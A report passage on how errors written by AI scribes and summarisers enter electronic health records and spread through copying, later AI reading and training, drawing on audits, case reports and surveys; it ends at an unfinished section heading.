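# How AI-generated errors compound when medical records are reused as context for later models

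## How does an AI error in a medical record become input for the next reader?

An electronic health record is the digital file of a patient's notes, test results, orders, medication lists and letters. Many people and systems add to it over the years, and most begin by reading what is already there. In the last few years, AI tools have also begun to draft consultation notes, summarise incoming letters and condense long files into a page. If one of these texts contains an error and nobody removes it, the next doctor, nurse or program reads the error as part of the patient's record.

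### A false diagnosis in London

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his mid-twenties who received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. He did not have diabetes and assumed the letter was an administrative mistake. The next day he happened to have a routine blood test. The nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they went through his record together.

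The entry that introduced the diabetes was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Annie, made by the company Anima Health, handles documents arriving at a general practice (a family doctor's surgery in Britain) and proposes a summary and codes for staff to check. The entry dated from around the time the man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but it did not mention tonsillitis. It recorded that he had come in with chest pain and shortness of breath from "likely angina due to coronary artery disease". It also listed type 2 diabetes, diagnosed late the previous year, and a series of drugs with doses. The patient and his other medical records contradicted all of this. The source document supposedly came from "Health Hospital", 456 Care Road, Health City.

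That address reads like filler from a sample letter, so Annie might have received little or none of the real document. This is a guess, because Anima Health did not respond to Nolan's questions.

Matthew Noble, a doctor who spoke for the National Health Service (NHS), said that a medical summariser, a staff member who condenses incoming documents for the record, had spotted the mistake and started on a corrected version, but then got distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". Noble called it a "one-off case of human error" and stressed that a human must review every document before filing. His account of the last step may well be right, but it doesn't explain where the false text came from. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such slips are "fairly inevitable" if the AI produces completely inaccurate summaries. Arithmetic supports this view, because if reviewers let through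 a fixed share of bad drafts, doubling the number of bad drafts will double the number of false entries that reach records.

It is less certain that the entry led to the invitation. Nolan presents the link as presumed, and her article contains no confirmation from the practice or the screening programme, but there is a plausible route. Government guidance, *Diabetic eye screening*, describes a system called GP2DRS that collects the details of patients aged 12 or over with a diabetes diagnosis from participating practices in England each month. It flags anyone who wasn't on the previous month's list to the local programme, which invites them for screening. NHS Digital's *General Practice to Diabetic Retinopathy Screening (GP2DRS)* describes the process as "entirely reliant on correct information being recorded in GP systems". If the practice filed a diabetes code along with Annie's summary,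 the next monthly collection could have picked it up without anyone reading the summary again.

The diagnosis would also have arrived by that route without the signs that it might be wrong. The fields that the guidance lists include the patient's name, address, NHS number and diabetes diagnosis, but not the letter behind the diagnosis or any note of who or what wrote it. Most human readers would have questioned "Health City", but those words would have stayed at the practice.

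### Who reads the record, and what a signature means

Besides screening programmes, hospital doctors, pharmacists and patients all work from the record, which can pass between organisations. *Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 99% of US hospitals and 91% of physicians had a certified electronic record by 2024. In 2025, 76% of non-federal acute care hospitals in the US could send patient information to other organisations, receive it, search for it and integrate it into their own files. The survey did not count errors, but it shows that a false entry made in one hospital can reach another hospital's files.

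These readers usually trust an entry because a clinician has signed it. The clinician reads a draft note, corrects what is wrong and signs it, and the note then stands as that clinician's account of the visit. Because the signature covers the whole note and does not show which sentences the clinician wrote, checked or simply left in place, a later reader has reason to take every line as a colleague's observation. Even before AI, clinicians copied text from older notes, which made that assumption less reliable. Nolan reports that the British regulator lists Annie as a Class I medical device, a low-risk category in which a clinician must review the output before it enters the record.

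### How a language model drafts an entry

The tools discussed here run on large language models, programs that have learned from a very large body of text which words tend to follow others. The model receives a text, called its context, and continues it piece by piece, with each piece depending on the context and on what the model has already written. A medical tool's context might include an instruction to summarise a letter, the letter itself, and as much of the patient's earlier record as the designers chose to supply.

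A model that drafts part of a medical record has not met the patient, and unless the designers add a separate check, no step compares the draft with primary evidence (a laboratory result, an image or the recording of the visit). The draft can therefore contain a false sentence that fits this kind of document perfectly. A model that reads existing notes has the same limitation. *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci, 2026) sets up a typical reading task in which a model receives every note from a hospital stay up to discharge, in chronological order and labelled by type, and must write the account of the stay for the discharge summary. If one of those notes lists a disease that the patient never had, the line arrives in the same form as the true ones around it. The model can notice a conflict with other notes, if there is one, but it cannot check the line with the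 patient.

*Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account from the Cleveland Clinic in the US, describes AI scribes as tools that record the conversation between patient and clinician, with consent, and turn it into a formatted draft note for the clinician to review, edit and sign. Annie works from documents, so it is not a scribe in this sense. Kuhn (2026), in *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, stresses that the draft is "not a direct record of the encounter". The tool captures sound, converts it into digital data, turns the data into text and then reshapes the text into a clinical document. A microphone can miss a word, speech recognition can turn one drug name into another, and the language model can drop or add something when it reshapes the text.

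According to *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe*, a study of the technology in England, scribes can produce patient letters, referrals and discharge letters as well as notes, and can fill in parts of the record directly if the hospital connects them to it. One misheard drug name could therefore appear in several documents, and a later reader who finds it in two places may take the second as confirmation of the first.

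### Fabrication, omission and distortion

AI-written entries contain different kinds of errors, and cases collected by the patient watchdog Healthwatch England illustrate each kind. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* describes a note in which a doctor told a patient to continue their Prozac, an antidepressant the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed. This is a fabrication, a statement that nothing in the encounter or the evidence supports. People often call it a hallucination when a model writes it.

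An omission is a clinically relevant statement, action or finding that is missing from the record. In one case, an AI summary left out that a consultant had told a patient to ask for more of their migraine medicine on repeat prescription.

A distortion changes the meaning of a true or hedged statement, for example by losing its date, its negation or its uncertainty. A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that underlies multiple sclerosis. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient was led to believe they had the damage. Liu and colleagues give a much subtler example, in which a doctor mentions that a local recurrence of cancer is "unlikely" only because the patient keeps asking about it. A model may then record recurrence as a possibility the doctor is actively considering.

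The Next Web describes the cases as real sentences that came out slightly wrong, with no hallucinated facts, which fits the demyelination result but not the invented Prozac prescription. A careful reader may catch an invented prescription if it clashes with the medication list. A distorted finding still refers to a real test and perhaps a real date, so it looks well supported. An omission leaves nothing on the page to question, and a model that works only from the record cannot restore the missing fact. Annie's entry both omitted the tonsillitis and invented the angina.

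None of this evidence shows how often this happens. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) draws on a poll of 4,039 adults and 44 volunteered stories. Several of the stories describe errors that the patient noticed but the health professional had missed, so errors can get past review. Healthwatch considers it unclear whether AI scribes produce more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians writing their own notes.

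### Reuse as context and reuse as training data

An error that has entered the record can reach later models in two quite different ways.

An AI error in a medical record can become input when a later model reads the record as context. For example, a tool that summarizes old notes before the patient's next appointment may repeat a false line from them. The error does not change the model itself. It can be repeated as soon as the entry is on file, so the delay is only the time until someone next opens the record, which is hours on a hospital ward and days or weeks for an outpatient. The error affects only that patient, though it can follow them to other institutions. If staff correct the entry, the next model to read it won't see the error unless a copy remains elsewhere in the file.

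An error can also become input through training, when developers adjust a model's internal parameters until it reproduces the patterns in many patients' records. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (He, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical patient with a small pneumothorax, a leak of air between the lung and the chest wall. AI-assisted reports on this patient keep stating "no acute findings". The reports stay in the record, developers later train a new model on them and others like them, and the model learns that such scans normally show no disease. A record or dataset is contaminated when it holds AI-written content that later users cannot distinguish from human observation.

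Training is slow by comparison. Enough records have to build up, and someone has to extract them, remove the names, and train, test and deploy a model, so the effect can appear only in the next generation of models. Research datasets lag further. In 2026, Liu and colleagues used hospital records published in 2016, partly because they predate language models and so provide an uncontaminated baseline. A company that trains on last month's notes could shorten the delay considerably, but it would still need to release a new model before any patient was affected.

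A single false diagnosis will normally have little effect among thousands of training records, so models mostly learn consistent errors, such as routinely leaving out rare findings. A model that has learned such an error can repeat it for patients whose own records are accurate, and correcting the original entries does not remove it from the model. Repeated over several generations, training on model output can lead to a loss of variety and accuracy known as model collapse. Errors from context reuse and from training also reinforce each other. For example, an error that models have copied through ten successive notes may appear ten times in the training data.

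### How much of the record AI now writes

Both routes depend on how much AI-written text there is. The American Medical Association surveyed US doctors in January and February 2026 for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of the 1,342 who answered the question on use, 30% used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, up from 20% in 2024. The share using it for billing codes, medical charts or visit notes rose from 21% to 28%. Use for chart summaries, where the AI reads the record, grew fastest of these, from 12% to 28%. The figures are self-reported, and the categories overlap, so the shares can't be added together.

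Adoption by institutions looks higher. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports that 62.6% of US hospitals using Epic's record software had adopted these tools by June 2025. Britain was at an earlier stage. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, an August 2025 survey of 1,003 general practitioners, 14% used an AI scribe and another 39% intended to start soon.

The share of notes written by AI scribes is a better measure of their use than the share of hospitals that have adopted them, because a hospital can count as an adopter while most of its doctors still type. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* followed a US network of emergency departments from May 2024 to June 2025. Half of the clinicians used the AI scribe, but it produced only 26,583 of 315,242 notes, about one in twelve. *Real-world evaluation of an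 ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* found that use grew from 2.7% of all outpatient consultations in September 2024 to about 31% in December 2025.

At the Spanish rate, a record is likely to contain AI-written text after only a few visits. If each visit had an independent 31% chance of an AI-drafted note, a patient with four visits would have a 77% chance of at least one. The real figure is probably somewhat lower because patients tend to go back to the same doctor, who either uses the tool or doesn't.

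## What does copy and paste show about how record errors spread?

Clinicians reused each other's text long before language models existed. They paste a paragraph from an old note into a new one, or press a button that copies all of yesterday's note into today's. Reusing text from an earlier note in either way is called copy-forward. Researchers have studied it for about two decades, and it is the closest precedent for an AI tool that writes the next entry from the last one.

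### How much of the record is copied

The largest count comes from Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system. *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) analysed all 104 million notes that its staff wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. A program marked any ten words in a row as duplicates if the same sequence had already appeared in that patient's notes. Of the 33 billion words, 50.1% were duplicates.

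A little over half of the duplicated text (54.1%) came from the same author's earlier writing and the rest came from other authors. Copying from a colleague is riskier, because a doctor who pastes her own examination from yesterday can remember doing it. Steinkamp and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent copying may be shared templates. Their method also misses paraphrased text.

The duplicated share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in notes from 2020. Part of that rise may be an artefact, because the dataset begins in January 2015 and a paragraph that a doctor copied from a 2014 note would have looked new.

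These figures measure repetition, and most repeated text is presumably correct, such as a drug allergy that should appear in each new note. Copied text can also be edited. *Safe Practices for Copy and Paste in the EHR* (Tsou, Lehmann and colleagues, 2017), a review of 51 publications, describes a small study of hospital notes in which nearly 90% of the copying came with substantial edits. Steinkamp and colleagues warn of "viral copies of errata" that multiply until nobody can correct them all, but their program could not tell whether a sentence was true.

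### Errors in copied intensive-care notes

Finding the errors requires comparing the copied text with primary evidence. In *The Growing Use of Copy-Paste and Its Impact on Creation and Propagation*, Grattan, Florig and colleagues (2026) did this for a medical intensive care unit in Portland, Oregon. They began with 60,127 daily progress notes written from 2017 to 2022 by residents (doctors in specialist training) and attendings (the senior doctors who supervise them). The record software logs where each character came from, so they did not have to infer copying from matching words.

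The copied share of the text in residents' notes rose from 42% to 56% over the period, while the share that residents typed or dictated fell from 18% to 9%. The rest came from templates. A resident's typical daily note on one patient was about three and a half single-spaced pages long. The attendings wrote much shorter notes, and the share of copied text in them did not change.

One reviewer then took a random sample of 180 resident notes from 2022 and excluded seven because the patient had left the unit that day. In the remaining 173, the reviewer checked only the copied passages against laboratory results, radiology reports, signed orders, consultants' advice and the log of drugs given from the 24 hours before the author finished the note. The reviewer found 521 errors, or about three per note across all 173, and 149 of the notes (86%) had at least one.

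Omissions made up 61% of the errors. One plan left out ampicillin, an antibiotic ordered for the patient every four hours. Another 28% were errors of commission, in which the note contradicted the evidence. One note recorded that the team was "holding" (pausing) quetiapine, a psychiatric drug, while the patient was still getting it. The remaining 11% were temporal errors, statements that were no longer true. One note recorded a better oxygen reading and the end of treatment with dobutamine, a heart drug, but the reading had since fallen and staff had restarted the drug.

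These types overlap. The study lists "No new imaging" as an error of commission because the patient had had two X-rays in the past day, but the phrase was carried forward from a two-day-old note and was presumably true when first written. Similarly, a plan that lacks an antibiotic may have been complete until staff started the drug. Stale text could therefore have caused far more than 11% of the errors.

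It is harder to say how many of the errors copying caused, because the reviewer checked no freshly typed text and every sampled note contained copied passages. That leaves nothing to compare the 86% with. A tired resident typing a plan from memory will also leave things out. If copying were the main cause, notes with more copied text should contain more errors. Grattan and colleagues found this only for temporal errors, and the correlation was weak, at 0.22 on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Omissions and commissions were not correlated with the share of copied text.

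The study also found that the total number of errors in a note was unrelated to how long the patient had been in the hospital, which gives little support to the idea that errors accumulate day after day. Temporal errors did increase slightly with length of stay (a correlation of 0.15). Some errors may still have persisted for days while others disappeared. The reviewer assessed each note separately and did not track errors from one note to the next, so the study cannot provide a carry rate, the share of errors in one text that reappear in the text written from it.

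These findings all come from one reviewer in one unit, and nobody assessed how much each error mattered. Of the 521 errors, 86 were in a routine safety checklist, and each of these counts the same as a missing antibiotic. The true number may be higher, because the reviewer could not check what patients had said about their symptoms.

### A spinal bleed that the notes missed

PSNet, the patient safety site of the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a hospital stay almost day by day in *"Copy and Paste" Notes and Autopopulated Text in the Electronic Health Records*. The patient, a 38-year-old man, arrived confused after a motorcycle crash.

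On day 6, scans showed no injury to his brain, vertebrae or ligaments. The radiologist did note a minimal amount of blood or fluid in the epidural space, which surrounds the spinal cord's outer covering, but said it was not compromising the cord. No progress note mentioned this finding.

From day 5 to day 10, the surgical team's notes contained the same physical examination, including the words "moves all extremities", because the software had filled in each one from an earlier note. The nurses' notes changed over those days. On day 7, a nurse recorded that the man pulled his legs away from a stimulus, and on day 8 that he did not. On day 9, a nurse wrote that he could not move his legs and added "team aware".

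Another scan on day 13 showed a large epidural hematoma (a collection of blood) pressing on the spinal cord in his neck. He had emergency surgery, but he left hospital almost completely paralysed below the base of the neck and was no better six months later.

Copying may not have caused the delay, which could have happened even if the surgeons had typed every note from scratch. Scott MacDonald, the doctor who wrote the case commentary, points out that the nurse may never have told the team, or may have told the wrong team. He also cites a study in which residents and attendings opened fewer than 20% of nurses' notes.

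The copied text made the problem harder to notice, though. Any doctor who opened the surgical notes on day 9 or 10 would have seen a normal examination, apparently from that day. An empty field would at least have shown that nobody had recorded one. The notes also left out the blood from day 6, so a reader who relied on them had no reason to suspect a bleed in the spine.

Tsou and colleagues describe a case in which the copied statement was itself accurate. A chemotherapy patient with a history of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, was admitted to hospital. The admission note specified heparin to prevent another clot, but nobody ordered it. After the patient moved to another service, doctors copied the statement for five days, presumably assuming that the patient was getting the drug. Shortly after discharge, the patient had another embolism. Copying had made a plan look like treatment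 the patient was already receiving, and only the list of orders could have shown that the drug had never been ordered.

### How often copying contributes to a missed diagnosis

Cases like these show that harm is possible, but not how common it is. The main estimate comes from Singh, Giardina and colleagues (2013), in *Types and Origins of Diagnostic Errors in Primary Care Settings*. They searched 212,165 primary care visits at two US health systems in 2006 and 2007 for those followed by an unexpected return visit or hospital stay within 14 days. Physicians reviewed some of these visits, plus others as controls, and found 190 in which the information already available should have led to the right diagnosis or to further tests but did not.

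In about 14 of the 190 cases (7.4%), the clinician had pasted earlier progress notes into the note for the visit. Copying mistakes contributed to the diagnostic error in five of those (35.7%), or 2.6% of all 190 cases. With so few cases, sampling error alone leaves a plausible range of about 1% to 6% for the true share. Failure to review earlier documentation contributed more often, in 15.3% of the 190 cases.

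The figure could be too low for today's records. Copying seems to have grown a great deal since 2007, and a reviewer who sees a doctor act on a false history may not realise that it was pasted. But "contributed" doesn't mean "caused", and some of the five diagnoses might have gone wrong anyway.

Tsou and colleagues found only one other study that linked copying to how patients fared. In that study, patients with diabetes reached their blood sugar target sooner when doctors documented more lifestyle advice in fresh words, but copied advice made no difference. The most likely explanation is that some of the copied sentences recorded conversations that never took place. The reviewers judged the evidence of direct risk to patients to be sparse, and the intensive-care study does not add to it because it did not look at harm.

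### Why clinicians keep copying

Clinicians know about these risks. In *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record*, Corby, Ash and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 doctors, advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners) and medical students at the university that also ran the intensive-care study. All of them said that copying can add errors to notes. They also called it "a survival mechanism" and a "necessary evil". They described pressure to see more patients, long lists of required content for billing and legal purposes, and no paid time for editing. Most had learned to copy from colleagues rather than in formal training. Some felt distress at signing notes that they had not had time to check.

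The interviewees were volunteers from one institution, so the interviews can't show how common such feelings are. They do explain why people keep doing something they disapprove of. Copying also has advantages. Pasting a radiology report preserves the radiologist's exact words and avoids the mistakes a doctor could make when retyping it.

The design of the record also encourages copying. The software is built around a new document for every visit and every author, so a fact that nobody copies forward stays in an old note that few people will open. Steinkamp and colleagues therefore regard copying as a rational response to a bad system. They would prefer a shared document that clinicians edit in place, with a history of changes.

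### What bans, training and labels achieved

Bans on copying have been hard to sustain, as we would expect if copying is a response to the system. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Restricted use of copy and paste in electronic health records*, studied a restriction in Taiwan and concluded that it "potentially improves healthcare quality". Grattan and colleagues accept that bans have reduced hospital readmissions but add that they have not curbed copying for long. Corby and colleagues consider restriction unworkable because clinicians depend so heavily on the tools. A successful ban could also do harm by leaving important facts scattered across hundreds of old notes.

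Training has worked better when combined with a redesigned note template. Kahn, Stewart and colleagues (2018), in *A Prescription for Note Bloat*, tested a new template for the daily note. According to Health Data Management's *Best practices, template improve EHR documentation quality*, interns at four university hospitals received the template and best-practice guidelines, and their notes then scored higher on every part of a standard quality scale. The trial was not randomised, so other factors may explain some of the gain. In the Portland unit, which had no such programme, residents' notes grew longer over the years and the share of copied text kept rising.

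The most detailed advice comes from a partnership of software vendors, clinicians and safety experts, for which Tsou and colleagues carried out their review. It has four recommendations:

- make copied material easy to identify
- make its provenance readily available, including who wrote it and when
- train staff in safe copying
- monitor how they copy

The first two depend on the software. Some organisations told the partnership that their systems slowed considerably when they began marking copied text, and a note full of different fonts and colours is hard to read. By 2018 at least one major product could show the source of every character in a note, but Dean (2018), in *EHR Copy and Paste and Patient Safety*, knew of very few organisations that systematically used such tools to improve notes. The Portland unit's software kept this kind of log while its residents copied more and more, so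 recording where text came from does not by itself change what people do.

### What carries over to AI-written text

A clinician can paste a page as easily as a line, but checking the page takes many times longer. MacDonald suggests in a PSNet commentary that carefully reviewing a pasted examination may take more work than documenting the current one with the software's other tools. AI drafts create the same imbalance, because the tool can produce three pages as easily as one, and the clinician who signs has to read them all.

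Copied text also loses its original date. Tsou and colleagues mention a comatose patient whose notes said "postoperative day 2" every day for five and a half weeks. A doctor who believed it told the family that the patient had just had surgery, and they never trusted that doctor again. Each copy appeared under the new note's date, so the phrase looked current. A language model that received only the latest note would have had the same misleading evidence as the doctor.

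Copying obscures authorship in a similar way. In one survey of dermatology residents in the same review, 83% said they had copied a previous author's account of a patient's medical, family or social history without confirming it. The new note carries the resident's name, although the resident may never have asked the patient about that history. Hirschtick (2012) argues in *Sloppy and Paste* that an electronic signature has come to mean only that the copying was accurate, with responsibility for the content left to unnamed earlier authors. A clinician who signs an AI draft without checking it does much the same, except that there may be no earlier author who saw or heard what the draft describes.

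Readers can then mistake a repeated error for a confirmed fact. Hirschtick describes a 78-year-old man who came to an emergency department with chest pain. The doctor saw "PE" in his past medical history, took it to mean pulmonary embolism, and ordered a CT scan to look for a new clot. When the doctor explained why, the man said he had never had a clot or taken blood thinners. The doctor traced the letters back through the record and found that somebody had used them nearly ten years earlier to mean "physical examination". Another clinician had probably pasted them under past medical history, and they had then spread from note to note and onto the man's problem list.

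The doctor corrected the record, but as Hirschtick observes, "PE was confirmed numerous times in the EMR and debunked only once". The copies all come from one misread abbreviation, so together they are no better evidence than the first mention. A reader cannot know this without tracing them, and few emergency doctors have time for that. An AI tool that summarises the same file also receives many mentions of an embolism and only one correction.

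Implausible errors can also last. In another PSNet case, a man's clinic record listed a caesarean section and a hysterectomy for several years. The operations were those of his wife, who often came with him to appointments. A doctor new to the practice noticed the error only because the man was moving away and had asked for his file.

### Where AI rewriting differs

Copied text can be traced because it keeps its wording. The emergency doctor could follow two letters back through a decade of notes. Researchers also rely on matching wording. Steinkamp and colleagues looked for ten identical words, and some earlier studies required forty. A language model usually rewords what it reads. If "moves all extremities" becomes "motor function preserved in arms and legs", the claim is the same but the phrases no longer match, so someone who later corrects the record by searching for the original words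 will miss the new version.

Rewording can also introduce errors that exact copying would not, while a citation makes the changed claim look well sourced. Human authors have done this in the literature on copying itself. Singh and colleagues found that copying mistakes contributed to 35.7% of the errors in which a clinician had pasted old notes, or 2.6% of all 190 errors. Dean cites them as finding that more than 35% of the 190 errors were due to copying. Al Bahrani and Medhi (2023), in *Copy-Pasting in Patients' Electronic Medical Records (EMRs)*, give "over 35%" in one place and 2.6% in another, citing the same study for both. Their abstract gives 35.7% as the share of physicians' workflow that relies on copying, probably through a further retelling.

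Pasting text into the wrong place can also change its meaning. Tsou and colleagues mention a family history of cancer that somebody copied into the patient's own list of active problems, after which insurers accused the patient of withholding information. But the words were still there to compare with the source.

If the share of duplicated text falls after hospitals adopt AI drafting, clinicians may be reusing less old material, or the software may be rephrasing just as much of it. A word-matching program like the one at Penn could not distinguish between these explanations, because it would count every paraphrase as new. As of late 2025, Corby and colleagues knew of no study that had measured how AI scribes affect the amount of copying.

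Grattan and colleagues have good reason to hope that scribes will remove much of the need to copy, since a scribe works from today's conversation and not from yesterday's note. MacDonald suggests that designers could prevent a tool from documenting any finding that nobody spoke aloud. With that safeguard, a scribe at the motorcyclist's bedside would have left the examination blank on any day when nobody examined him. A tool that drafts the daily note from earlier notes would instead have started from the recorded finding "moves all extremities".

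## What errors do AI tools write into records, and why does review miss them?

AI scribes can document examinations that never happened. In one recorded telephone consultation, the clinician says that they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot. The AI scribe's note of the call still contains a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. The patient had probably mentioned the rash during the call, and the scribe recorded the patient's report as the clinician's observation. A rule against documenting findings that nobody spoke aloud would therefore not prevent every error of this kind.

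The example comes from *One note in three* by Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), an audit of errors in AI-drafted notes before any clinician had corrected them.

### An audit of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial scribes and collected 565 notes. In 57 of the consultations, British clinicians talked to actors playing patients. Another 45 came from a collection of US outpatient visits, and the team wrote the remaining 40. Most of the notes date from August 2026, so the products were current.

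AI models did most of the checking. One model searched every note twelve times, eleven times for a particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then checked each of these against the transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could justify doing so, and a third model settled disagreements. This left 618 findings. Different searches sometimes found the same mistake, so the number of distinct errors is about 265 to 529, depending on how they are grouped.

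Of the 565 notes, 177 (31.3%) contained at least one surviving error. The rate ranged from 21% to 42% across products, but Fox and colleagues decline to rank them, partly because two products processed audio while the third received a written transcript. The team's own scenarios did not inflate the overall figure, even though 30 of them contained details that scribes tend to mishandle. Notes on those 30 contained errors less often (18.3%) than notes on the British recordings (43.4%).

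Two clinicians checked small, separate samples without knowing which findings the models had accepted. A doctor on the team upheld 20 of 21 accepted findings, and a clinician with no other involvement upheld all 12. They also judged all 13 rejected findings in their samples to be real errors. It is unclear from these samples whether the models rejected many real errors or clinicians tend to agree when someone points to a suspected error.

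None of the products had access to a patient record, which made some errors more likely. A patient who gave his name as John Smith was recorded as "a 32-year-old woman", and another, whose name was inaudible, was recorded as "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. When a patient said that pain had started "yesterday", one scribe wrote a calendar date. A scribe connected to the record would usually have the patient's name and the visit date. Excluding invented identities and dates, 24.8% of the notes still contained an error. A connected scribe might also make mistakes that this test could not reveal, such as repeating an outdated entry from the record.

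### Guesses and plans recorded as facts

The scribes also filled gaps that supplying a name and a date would not have prevented. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to the allergy question was inaudible, and the note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is a standard early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a later reader could withhold it without good reason. The largest group of findings, 111 of the 618, concerned allergies and medication. One note gave half the dose of paracetamol that the clinician had specified. Another replaced ibuprofen, which the patient took for menstrual cramps, with nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned.

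Invented examinations account for 42 findings, or about 13 distinct errors. They come from ten consultations whose transcripts show that nobody examined the patient, and two of the three products made the mistake. Fox and colleagues could not calculate a rate because they did not know how many of the other consultations took place by telephone. One note records a temperature the patient had taken at home as 13.7°C and lists it among the clinician's own measurements. Any reader would dismiss that number, but a plausible temperature would have passed as a reading from the clinic.

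A different error began when a clinician proposed a thumb spica, a splint that keeps the thumb still, and immediately took it back, saying "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Notes from two AI scribe products recorded the splint as applied, as if the withdrawn proposal were the final decision. Searching the transcript for "thumb spica" would not expose the error, because the clinician did say those words. This was a single consultation, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur.

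AI scribes also recorded plans as completed actions. In one case, the patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, but the scribe recorded it as done in the clinic that day. In another, a scribe recorded a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both. Days of copying made the chemotherapy patient's heparin plan look like treatment already given, but a scribe can introduce the same error in the first note.

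Fox and colleagues graded 476 of the findings as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a clinical decision or affect safety. The earlier steps had already removed most of the minor errors, so this does not mean that most scribe errors are dangerous.

### Why published error rates disagree

The 31.3% depends heavily on the instruction to reject any finding that the models could defend rejecting. To measure this, Fox and colleagues had one of the models review 1,295 possible errors from 115 of the notes again, with the same transcripts and settings but a more lenient instruction. The model was now to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

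The model accepted 9.3% of the possible errors under the strict instruction and 79.0% under the lenient one. The share of notes with at least one accepted error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%. The choice of model also mattered. Working alone under the strict instruction, the second company's model found errors in 54.8% of the same notes.

Neither instruction gives the true rate, because people disagree about what counts as an error. A strict reviewer may accept a reasonable inference, and a lenient one may flag a fact under the wrong heading. To interpret a claim that a scribe makes errors in 5% or 50% of notes, readers therefore need to know what the reviewers counted as an error. Fox and colleagues cite a company's own study in which the share of flagged notes fell from 35.2% to 9.1% once reviewers treated clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

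The choice of standard also affects which errors appear most common. Omissions made up 23.1% of the findings in this audit but between 54% and 86% in earlier audits with human reviewers. The strict models accepted 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. A reviewer can fairly easily establish that a fact in the note never came up in the conversation, but deciding that a missing fact should have been included takes judgement, which gives a strict reviewer more grounds for rejection. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, the models rejected ten because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, where a doctor who looked only in the usual section would still have missed it.

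*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) also measured the share of notes with at least one omission, using real clinic visits. Physicians at the University of California, Davis, rated drafts that an AI scribe had written for their own patients in the summer of 2024. They found omissions in 18% of 356 notes, close to the 15.4% in the Fox audit, and hallucinations in 11.5%. Nineteen notes (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and a less serious error listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's. Because the physicians did the rating, the figures leave out any errors they overlooked.

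Rates per sentence look much lower. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) studied notes that language models wrote from consultations. Fox and colleagues report that 50 doctors annotated 12,999 sentences from these notes and found fabrications in 1.47% of them. The doctors also judged that the notes omitted 3.45% of transcript sentences. The researchers are affiliated with Tortus AI, a company in this field, so they had an interest in the result.

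The 1.47% rate per sentence is compatible with a high rate per note. If notes have 25 sentences, each with an independent 1.47% chance of containing a fabrication, about 31% of notes will contain at least one. The true share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations. The 31% matches Fox's headline figure only by coincidence, since Fox's figure also covers omissions and other errors.

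### How human-written notes compare

Clinicians also make mistakes in notes, but the Fox audit had no human-written notes for comparison. The error rate from the Portland intensive-care unit cannot serve as that comparison, because the reviewer there checked copied text against hospital data, while Fox's models checked drafts against a single conversation.

Fox and colleagues cite a study by a scribe company that compared AI and physician notes on the same encounters. It reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physician notes. The absolute figures are hard to interpret because reviewers answered a single yes-or-no question, but they answered the same question for both sets of notes. The company had no obvious reason to make its own product look worse, which makes the gap more credible.

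A larger comparison measured the quality of notes rather than counting errors. HealthDay (2026) reports on a study by Ashok Reddy and colleagues that compared 11 AI scribes with 18 human note-takers, using recordings of five standard primary care cases. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes came from AI, scored the notes on ten aspects of quality, for a maximum of 50 points. The human notes scored higher in all five cases. The largest gap was in a case of acute low back pain, where the human notes averaged 43.8 points and the AI notes averaged 20.3. The AI notes scored furthest below the human notes on thoroughness, organisation and usefulness.

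People who write up a standard case for a study probably take more care than a doctor at the end of a full clinic, so the gap may be smaller in practice. The ten scores also make the scale look more dependable than it is. An older study that Fox and colleagues mention used the original version of the scale, and two ratings of the same emergency department notes hardly correlated (0.07, where 1 is perfect).

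Other comparisons are at least partly more favourable to AI. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study of 710 emergency visits in which notes by an AI tool were similar in quality to human scribes' notes for adults but worse for children. Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg (2026), in *From authoring to editing*, cite evaluations in which AI notes were more thorough and better organised than physicians' notes but less accurate and less consistent. The thoroughness finding contradicts Reddy's result. Differences in products, cases and raters, or an unreliable scale, could explain the conflict.

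The evidence leans towards human notes being more accurate than those written by AI scribes, but it isn't strong enough to say how many extra errors a hospital should expect when it adopts an AI scribe. The spread of errors also depends less on how many there are than on whether someone catches them before signing the note.

### Errors that begin with an interpreter

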